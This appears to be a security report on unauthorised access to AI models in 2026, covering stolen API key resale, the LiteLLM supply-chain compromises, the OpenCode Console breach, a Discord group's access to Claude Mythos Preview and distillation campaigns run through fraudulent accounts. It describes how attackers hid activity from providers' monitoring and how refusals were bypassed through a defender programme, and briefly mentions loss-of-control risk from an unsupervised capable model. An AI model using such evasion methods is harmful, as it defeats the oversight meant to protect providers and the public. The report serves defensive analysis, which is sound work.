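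The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify this, and the seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate. A stolen key lets the buyer use a model under someone else's identity and at someone else's expense. Help Net Security says the arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training, but a stolen key does not in itself change how a model responds, and the provider can still refuse harmful requests.

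### Revoked keys and replacement accounts

Revoking keys did affect the resale services' customers. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Google believes they probably happened because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. Unlike the operator with 55 DeepSeek keys, Jet Night seems to have depended on a few company accounts with very high limits, so losing one mattered more. The outages do not show whether its customers left.

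Google's researchers found AI access on sale at discounts of up to 97%, and some sellers promised free new credentials if the provider blocked the first account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. With that guarantee, a buyer loses only a little time when an owner or provider cuts off access, and the seller bears the cost of a replacement.

A seller's profit depends on how long each stolen account lasts. Suppose a seller charges $60 for a month of guaranteed access and pays $5 for each account. If accounts last three days, the seller needs ten of them, which cost $50, and keeps $10. If providers and account owners cut that to one day, the seller needs 30 accounts, which cost $150, and loses $90. Faster revocation can therefore make resale unprofitable even if it doesn't stop every theft.

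If the seller in this example paid $10 for each stolen account, accounts would have to last at least five days for the seller to break even. Google's September 2026 report found that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums had more than doubled during the year. Revocation might have been making working accounts scarce, but growing demand could explain the higher prices just as well, since ITmedia says that the numbers of buyers and sellers had both risen sharply.

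## Breaches of tools that hold many customers' keys: LiteLLM and OpenCode

Attacking a tool that many companies share can give a thief all of their keys, whereas breaking into one company usually yields only that company's. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, gateway software that organisations run themselves. In October, someone broke into OpenCode Console, an online service that stores its customers' keys.

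A gateway such as LiteLLM holds an organisation's keys for all the providers it uses, and gives staff separate keys that work only at the gateway. It also controls who can use which model and tracks what they spend, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, which puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month. A thief with the provider keys can bypass the gateway and its limits, while an employee's gateway key gives a thief only that employee's access.

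Some owners protect these gateways badly. The security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, whose owners may be more careful.

### The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026

Many programmers install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers reach victims by tampering with software the victims already trust.

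The attack began with a different program. LiteLLM's build system, which tested and published each release, ran a security scanner called Trivy, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that connected the scanner to the releases:

- The build system did not pin Trivy, meaning that it did not insist on one known version.
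- Every step ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI.

Correcting any one of these would probably have stopped this attack, as the kill chain's main claim predicts.

The malicious code searched each victim's computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings where programs often keep API keys. It sent what it found to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the code.

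Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, by a security company, gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 (time from LiteLLM) |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | Researchers at FutureSearch discover the attack |
| 12:44 | Attackers flood the public discussion of it with spam and close the thread |
| 13:38 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which blocks further downloads |
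| 15:27 | The malicious versions are deleted |

FutureSearch noticed the attack because the attackers' code in version 1.82.8 mistakenly kept starting new copies of itself until the researchers' computer crashed. If the attackers had stopped at version 1.82.7, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the packages at around 11:20, after about 40 minutes. This is more than two hours before the time Integrity360 gives. The longer period is the safer assumption for users deciding whether to replace their credentials. LiteLLM's own warning covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00.

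The quarantine stopped new installations but did not remove the malicious code from computers that already had it, or from software that companies had built with it that day. It also could not recover stolen credentials, so LiteLLM told users to replace every secret on affected machines. Some users may not have known they were affected, because other AI tools install LiteLLM automatically.

Organisations that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official image, a ready-made copy of the software with all its components, avoided the attack because the image used pinned versions. A programmer who had installed the package on a laptop could lose every key stored there.

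In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). This count shows how widely the attack spread, but a company's domain can appear in the archive without the attackers having a working AI key from that company. Nobody has published a count of the stolen keys that thieves used to run models.

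Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, linked a breach of its own to the compromise. Information from that breach reportedly later helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not open to the public.

Researchers attribute the March attack to a group called TeamPCP. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) identifies the group as UNC6780 and reports that attackers tried to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks, including for ransomware and extortion. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Resale services could therefore buy keys stolen in a supply-chain attack without carrying one out themselves.

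### The key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke

The second attack began with a mistake of the kind described in the honeypot experiments. On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM's staff published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) describes what followed, based on LiteLLM's own analysis:

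1. On 10 October, 136 days after the key became public, an attacker used it to enter the internal tool.
2. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation account, which gave the attacker control of all its code.
3. The attacker used this access to steal similar tokens from two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker triggered a malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

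Until earlier that week, LiteLLM had required approval from an account locked to a particular device. It then relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. Two-person approval defends well against one dishonest employee but offers little protection against someone who has stolen two people's tokens. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route at the first step.

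The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and received about 49,000 downloads. This figure may overstate the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times. LiteLLM would normally get roughly 237,000 downloads in that time, based on Help Net Security's figure of about 23 million a week. The number was probably lower because many users had pinned an earlier version.

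In October the official gateway images were malicious too, and they stayed available until 14:20. This exposed organisations that always fetched the latest image, which had been safe in March. The malware also tried to read the gateway's database of provider keys.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach. That was up to two and three-quarter hours after PyPI removed the package. The removal prevented further thefts, but only the owners or AWS could stop the attacker from using credentials already stolen. An owner who replaced the credentials as soon as PyPI removed the package may still have been in time.

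### CVE-2026-40217 and the danger of updating late

An intruder can also attack a gateway directly. An intruder in Google's November report used a flaw, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary LiteLLM keys into administrator credentials. An ordinary key may, for example, let one employee use two models up to a monthly budget. An administrator controls the whole gateway, including its users and provider connections.

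OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities, describes the flaw slightly differently. In its record, CVE-2026-40217 lets someone run their own code on the gateway, but by default they must already have an administrator's credential. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* offers a likely explanation, because it describes how the flaw, combined with two others, gave a user with few permissions administrator access and control of the server. The intruder may have used the same combination, or found a gateway with unusual settings.

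Other flaws gave similar access. The security company Check Point found one that let even users with read-only access reach administrative functions. Another let any user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and capture the provider keys. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck called them "familiar application security failures" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. An attacker can use these flaws without access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems.

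LiteLLM fixed the Check Point flaws in version 1.83.9 and CVE-2026-40217 in version 1.83.11, so gateway owners needed to update promptly. But owners who updated promptly on 24 March or 21 October installed malware. In both attacks, the malicious version was gone within about five hours, so waiting one day before installing routine releases would have avoided both. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned such a waiting period for LiteLLM's own components.

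Waiting leaves an owner exposed when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. The owner can make an exception for urgent fixes, or block the vulnerable function in the meantime, as OSV recommends for CVE-2026-40217. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware first. If FutureSearch had also waited a day, someone else would have had to find the March attack.

### The OpenCode Console breach

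OpenCode is an AI assistant for programmers. Its optional online service, Console, stores a team's provider keys so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder reached an old system that the company was shutting down. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that 1.4% of Console users may have had their keys exposed. Keys stored only in the OpenCode program on users' own computers were not at risk.

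OpenCode emailed the affected users on the morning of 17 October and told them to revoke their keys at each provider. It also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some users had already discovered the misuse. One developer, Chris Sinco, received spending alerts from all three companies before going to bed, according to Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026).

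Users reported these charges:

| User | Unauthorised charges |
|---|---|
| Colin Parsons | $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic |
| Preston Zeller | $1,700 in total |
| A Reddit user | $400 at Anthropic |
| Another Reddit user | About €200 at Google, which then suspended the project |
| An unnamed user | More than $700 at OpenAI, before disconnecting the key |

These reports come from the users themselves, and people with large losses are more likely to post about them. OpenCode has said only that keys "may have been exposed", not that anyone copied or used them. But one developer's accounts at three providers showed unusual spending on the same night, which is strong evidence that the intruder took working keys.

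OpenCode described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack", meaning that somebody wanted to use the models' answers to train another model. The company has not explained why it believes this. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to using the term for a cyberattack that steals API keys. Someone who wants large numbers of answers for training may steal keys to get them, but a reseller's customers would also produce heavy use, and the published charges do not show what the requests were for.

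OpenCode has also not disclosed:

- what the old system was, how the intruder reached it or when the access began
- how it stored the keys, and how many there were
- how many people make up the 1.4%.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) puts OpenCode's monthly users at about 13 million. That figure appears to cover the whole product rather than Console alone, so it does not show how many people were affected.

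The company's investigators tried to analyse the malicious code with AI models, but the models refused because the code triggered their safety filters. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that the team solved this by joining an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders less restricted models. An attacker using an open-weight model may not face this delay.

### The maker, the owner and the provider

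The maker of a tool can act earliest. OpenCode could have deleted the customers' keys from the old system before shutting it down, and LiteLLM could have revoked its master key in May. But once a thief has copied a provider key, the maker can do little except warn people. Deleting the key from Console does not revoke it, and a budget set there does not limit the thief's use, because the thief's requests go straight to the provider.

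The key's owner can revoke it, but first has to know about the theft. Some OpenCode customers learned of it from spending alerts before the company told them. Alerts don't help owners whose normal use is heavy enough to hide a theft. For three weeks, attackers used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR's researchers routinely generate so much traffic that the theft was hard to distinguish from their work. The key drew on free credits, and METR had no way to cap spending on it.

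A provider can revoke every exposed key to its own service at once, without waiting for the owners. Anthropic revoked the keys it believed the OpenCode breach had compromised, and Google disabled keys and suspended projects where it detected misuse. OpenAI said it was working with OpenCode to restore customers' access and refund the credits used in the attack. That is better treatment than most victims of stolen cloud access can expect, going by Unit 42's account.

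The main benefit of mass revocation is that it protects owners who respond slowly. Suppose that 60% of owners revoke their keys four hours after a theft, 30% after a day and 10% only after a week. The average key then stays usable for

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 + 0.1 × 168 = 26.4 hours,

and the slowest tenth of owners account for almost two-thirds of that time. If the provider revokes all the remaining keys after 12 hours, the average falls to

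0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 hours.

The provider has to know which keys to revoke. A tool's maker can supply a list if it knows what the intruder accessed, which is one reason for it to contact providers immediately. Otherwise the provider must look for suspicious traffic, and it sometimes notices a leaked key before the maker discloses a breach. According to Trend Micro, OpenAI reportedly warned a customer of the hosting company Vercel about a leaked key on 10 April 2026, nine days before Vercel disclosed a breach.

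Mass revocation also stops legitimate programs that use the same keys. If a company had stored one key in both Console and its customer service chatbot, revoking that key would cut off both without warning. Revocation may still be the better choice when thieves are already using many of the keys, but a provider that acts on weak evidence could cause more disruption than the theft.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. The security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes. At the Jet Night rate of $2,100 a minute, a 23-minute delay would cost the owner about $48,000.

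### Whether to keep all the keys in one place

Security advisers often recommend a gateway because it reduces the number of copies of each key. When an employee leaves or loses a laptop, the administrator can cancel one gateway key without changing anything at the provider. The gateway also records everyone's use in one place and can set a budget for each person. If METR's researcher had held only a gateway key with a budget, the thief could not have spent more than that budget, even though the provider offered no spending cap.

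The drawback of a shared gateway is that one break-in can expose everything it holds. Its log can also become a target. LiteLLM found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that recorded full responses could store the token.

To compare the options using invented figures, suppose a company has 50 developers, each with a 2% chance of leaking a key in a given year, so it expects one leak a year. Suppose also that a gateway has a 5% chance of a break-in that exposes the provider key, and that a thief always spends up to the limit.

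| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| All 50 developers have a copy of one provider key, limited to $100,000 | 64% chance of at least one leak × $100,000 = $64,000 |
| Each developer has a separate provider key, limited to $500 | 1 leak × $500 = $500 |
| A gateway limits each developer to $500, and its provider key is limited to $100,000 | $500 + 5% × $100,000 = $5,500 |
| The same gateway, with its provider key limited to $10,000 | $500 + 5% × $10,000 = $1,000 |

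The gateway is much safer than handing out copies of a shared key, even though a break-in would expose that key. Separate, limited keys are safer still but harder to manage, because with three providers the company would have 150 keys to issue and cancel. Some providers may also not offer per-key limits. The last two rows differ only in the limit set at the provider, which still applies when a thief bypasses the gateway.

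The 5% figure may be too low for a service like Console, because intruders have more reason to attack a service where one break-in can yield many customers' keys. In August 2026, attackers also stole OpenAI and Anthropic keys from customers of Zeabur, a Taiwanese cloud platform, and used them at the customers' expense, according to OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). Customers who run a private gateway don't share a database with strangers, but a malicious release like the one in October can reach many private gateways on the same day.

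A gateway also makes network restrictions more practical, because it can send all the company's requests from one address. If the provider accepts the company's keys only from that address, a thief who copies them from the gateway's database cannot use them elsewhere. The restriction would not stop someone who takes control of the gateway itself, as an intruder could with CVE-2026-40217, because the requests would still come from the permitted address.

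## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, members of a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The danger was what they could use the model to do, whereas the main harm in most of the thefts described so far was financial.

Anthropic announced a restricted release on 7 April. Under Project Glasswing, companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco would use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers found them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* puts the number of firms at 40.

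### From the announcement to the news report

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the access on 21 April. It relied on documents and on one anonymous person, who was apparently the contractor whose access the group had used. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes the report at length, gives this sequence:

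1. The Discord channel's members hunted for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that searched GitHub and other unsecured websites.
2. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software, through a company for which they had done contract work.
3. On 7 April, the group guessed the model's online location from the format that Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had come out in the Mercor breach.
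4. The group then used Mythos regularly, for tasks such as building simple websites, which they hoped would not attract Anthropic's attention.
5. The person showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg published its report 14 days after the access began.

Anthropic confirmed much less than this, saying only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its "third-party vendor environments" (computer systems set up for outside companies that work for it). According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it had found no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems.

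| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos | Bloomberg saw a demonstration, and Anthropic was investigating |
| They got in through a vendor environment | The group's account, and the subject of Anthropic's investigation |
| The activity did not spread further | Anthropic had found no evidence that it did |
| The access began on 7 April | The group's account only |
| Nobody ran cybersecurity prompts | The group's account only |
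| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The group's account only |

The claim about cybersecurity prompts is the most important and the hardest to check. A demonstration can prove that the group had access that day, but not what its members had asked on other days. The person had an obvious interest in making the group look harmless and may not have known what every other member did. Whoever ran the environment could settle the question if they kept logs of the requests.

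It is unclear who ran the system involved. Daily Sabah describes a system reserved for Anthropic's vendors, which Anthropic could have run. Unnamed sources told Techopedia that the activity involved an external development platform and not Anthropic's production API (Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*). If a vendor ran the platform, Anthropic may have seen only the vendor's traffic, much as a provider sees all the users behind a gateway as a single customer.

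As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. It has not said how many people used the model, what they asked, when it cut them off or whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. Its reference to "a report" suggests that it learned of the access from journalists.

### The steps in ATLAS terms

The table maps the known steps to ATLAS tactics. It also includes tactics that could have been used but about which no information is public.

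| ATLAS tactic | What is known | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The group collected clues from public websites and the Mercor breach | Little, once the naming format had leaked |
| Initial Access | It used a contractor's existing permission | A narrower account, or one that ended with the contract |
| Discovery | It guessed where Mythos was | A vendor environment from which nobody could reach Mythos |
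| AI Model Access | It used Mythos for about two weeks | A permission check for each model |
| Defense Evasion | It says it chose harmless tasks to avoid notice | An alert based on who was using the model |
| Persistence | Nothing public on whether it created further accounts | Credentials that soon expire, and regular reviews of accounts |
| Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | Nothing public, though Anthropic found no sign of spread beyond the vendor environment | Separate environments for each vendor |
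| Collection, Exfiltration | Nothing public on whether it saved data or the model's answers | Limits on what contractors can download |
| Impact | No known harm to anyone outside Anthropic | Withdrawing access as soon as someone noticed |

The group needed the contractor's permission to get in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says that the group got in by guessing the model's address, although its headline also mentions a contractor's environment. In Bloomberg's account, the group guessed where to send requests, and the requests were accepted because of the contractor's permission. A stranger who guessed the address would presumably have been refused.

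How the other members got in is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor opened the model to others. Nobody has explained whether they shared a login, used a proxy or watched one person type, and each of these would call for a different defence.

### Which permission was missing

With a permission check for each model, the server checks whether the account may use the requested model, rather than only whether the account is valid. Bedrock's permission policies already allow this.

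Anthropic has not disclosed whether the contractor was supposed to have access to Mythos. If not, this check should have stopped the group at its first request, and guessing correctly would not have helped. The group claims to have used other unreleased models too, which suggests that one account opened everything in the environment and that the contractor may not have been meant to use Mythos. A Slashdot commenter also concluded that one account opened everything, and asked why Anthropic had not created a separate permission for a model it considered so dangerous.

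But the contractor evaluated Anthropic's models, and models have to be evaluated before release. If Anthropic had approved the contractor's company to test Mythos, a separate access check for each model would have let the contractor in. The breach would then have been sharing access with the rest of the group, and the useful defences would be those that make sharing difficult, such as tying the login to one managed computer, requiring a physical security key, or looking for one account in use from several places at once.

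Limiting the account's access helps in both situations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* recommends giving third parties only the access they need. For an evaluator, this could mean access to two named models for one set of tests, with an end date. Nobody has said whether the person's contract was still running in April. If it had ended, closing the account on the last day would have prevented the incident.

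Separating the vendors' environments limits what one careless or dishonest contractor can reach. If only two of a developer's ten vendors need a restricted model, the developer can keep it out of the other eight environments, so staff at those vendors can't find it by guessing addresses. Separate environments cost more to run, and they don't protect against a contractor at either of the two vendors that need the model.

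### Alerts on a restricted model

Alerts on content or spending would probably have missed this group, because a request for a simple website is neither suspicious nor expensive. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Glasswing partners paid $125 per million output tokens, so a website that took 20,000 tokens would have cost about $2.50.

An alert on the user's identity is more promising, because a restricted model has a short list of permitted users. A new account is unremarkable on a model with millions of customers, but a request from an outsider to a model that only 40 firms may use warrants a phone call. The alert also works on the first day, before there is any history of normal use for comparison.

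A developer that can write such an alert can also write a permission check that refuses the request. The alert is still worth having in case someone misconfigures the permissions, provided it uses a separate list of permitted users. If both use the same list, a contractor added to it by mistake gets access without triggering the alert.

A later incident suggests that Anthropic can react quickly to activity on its own systems. In October 2026, researchers from Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, but not customers' conversations or the models' parameters. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed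 the access the same day (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*). The comparison with April is rough, because an agent breaking into a company's systems is easier to notice than a contractor using a valid account, but it suggests that Anthropic should want the same monitoring in the environments its vendors use.

### Why a secret address is not an access control

An address identifies where to send a request but, unlike an access control, doesn't check whether the sender is permitted to make it. If a model's only protection is that few people know its address, anyone who learns the address has the same access as the intended users.

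Addresses are also hard to keep secret. Every legitimate user has to know the address, and it ends up in their programs, logs and documentation. A developer can revoke one person's key, but to keep the address secret from someone who already knows it, the developer has to move the model and give every legitimate user the new address.

They are easy to guess too, because developers name things consistently so that their own staff can find them. Suppose that a model's address contains its name, one of 20 possible version labels and a date within the past year. Once the name is public, as the name Mythos was on 7 April, there are

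20 × 365 = 7,300

possible addresses. Someone who tries one a second will get through them all in about two hours. A random key of 128 bits, by comparison, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at the same speed would take around 10³¹ years. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's real format is not public, but they show how a group could plausibly find a model on the day of its announcement.

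An obscure address adds some protection to a real permission check because it keeps casual visitors away. The server can help by returning the same error whether a model does not exist or the account is not allowed to use it. In the 2024 Laravel case, AWS returned more specific errors, from which the thieves learned exactly what their stolen credentials could do.

Anthropic may have relied on obscurity before. A forum user called tymoteusz compared the incident to an earlier leak, in which outsiders found unpublished blog posts about Mythos through their web addresses. The mistakes are similar, but unauthorised access to a model can cause more than a one-time embarrassment, because outsiders can keep using the model until someone cuts off their access.

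### Restricting a dangerous model to trusted users

Anthropic's plan depended heavily on controlling who could use the model. IBTimes UK describes the version given to partners as unguarded, so Anthropic could not rely on the model's refusals to stop an outsider from using it in an attack.

Critics concluded that the plan had failed. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out in its title that hobbyists had the model before the American government's cybersecurity agency. The group got it on the first day, and IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) stresses that their techniques were ordinary and well known. An intelligence service could bribe or deceive a contractor in the same way, and it would not show a reporter that it had access. The public knows about this group only because one person talked,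 so the absence of other known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

The group may have posed a risk even if it meant no harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that unauthorised users could inadvertently cause serious failures if they give a very capable model a difficult goal and some freedom to act. That risk is small when someone asks for a simple website, but it grows if they connect the model to real systems and leave it to work unsupervised.

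The case for the policy is that it kept the model from almost everyone. A general release would have given far more people access on the first day, including criminals. The only outsiders known to have gained access were a handful of people who said they had attacked nobody. Meanwhile, the partners used their head start to find and fix vulnerabilities. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, and Mozilla patched 271 in one version of Firefox. The 10,000 figure counts flaws whether or not they have been fixed, and each remains dangerous until the software's owner repairs it and users install the update.

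The reply is convincing for ordinary criminals, most of whom want something that works today and will not spend months cultivating a contractor. It is much weaker for capable states, which are also the attackers most likely to make good use of the model. Restricted release is therefore better understood as a way to delay dangerous people's access to a model than as a way to keep all of them from getting it.

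The time it buys depends on how many organisations have access. Suppose that each has a 1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a month is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

and with 200 it is about 87%. On 2 June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each new member can fix more software but also adds employees and contractors who might share their access. The expansion made sense if the most dangerous flaws had already been fixed by June, or if Anthropic had improved its controls since April. Contractors like the one in this case add to the risk without appearing in the count of partners at all.

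Another advantage of providing restricted access through a provider's servers is that the provider can withdraw it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled most access within hours. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. Anthropic could evidently distinguish between organisations. It could have cut off the Discord group just as quickly if it had known which account to close.

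Once a thief has copied a model's parameters, nobody can cut off the thief's access, because the thief can run the model on other computers without sending requests to Anthropic. Anthropic later paused training of its next flagship model for more than a month, partly to better protect against such theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

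## Misuse through accounts the attackers opened themselves

An attacker can misuse an AI service without stealing a key, by opening an account, paying for it and sending requests as any customer does. This is still unauthorised model use if the provider forbids the activity or does not serve the attacker's country.

The attack has four stages: the attacker opens accounts, arranges payment, tries out the model, and uses it on a large scale. The provider may be able to see all four, whereas the first stages of an attack with a stolen key take place in the customer's systems. But honest customers go through the same stages, so a new account and a first payment give the provider little reason to act.

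### Three Chinese labs and 24,000 accounts

Developers routinely distil their own large models by training smaller, cheaper ones on the outputs, but most leading American providers forbid customers to do this without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell it.

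| Lab | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
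| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, network infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

The average account made about 670 exchanges. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted weeks to months. Over 30 days, 670 exchanges come to about 22 a day, which is normal for a programmer. The individual requests also looked normal. A request to analyse some data and explain the reasoning is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

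Anthropic could therefore recognise the campaigns only after large-scale use. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic has not said how many of the 13 million exchanges took place before it detected the campaign, or when it first had evidence against the other two labs. Klein called the labs' gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not measure them precisely.

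### How the accused companies and China responded

None of the three labs had replied to Fox News when it published its article. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN had also asked them for comment, and that DeepSeek had not responded publicly to a similar accusation OpenAI had made earlier that month.

In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and had switched rapidly between methods of access to avoid detection. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China's progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*, 2026). In September, China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, arguing that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have distilled Chinese models (Xinhua,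 *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

That argument defends distillation but leaves open whether the labs used accounts opened under false identities. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse American developers of training on others' data without permission. This may reduce sympathy for Anthropic, but it has no bearing on who controlled the 24,000 accounts.

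Anthropic's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. The company competes with these labs and used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim about that model. But proving that distillation produced a particular model is much harder than proving that a lab sent the requests.

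The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. Some of its details need caution. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

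### The labs came back

Banning the accounts did not end the campaigns. The proxy services spread their traffic over many accounts and replaced each one they lost. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

By September 2026, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including the original three. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's new figure is about 80 times its total in the February report, although better detection may account for part of the increase.

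Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It had two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (home internet connections that hide where traffic comes from). When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how hard each account worked, assuming that all the accounts were active throughout the period.

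| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, one episode | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |

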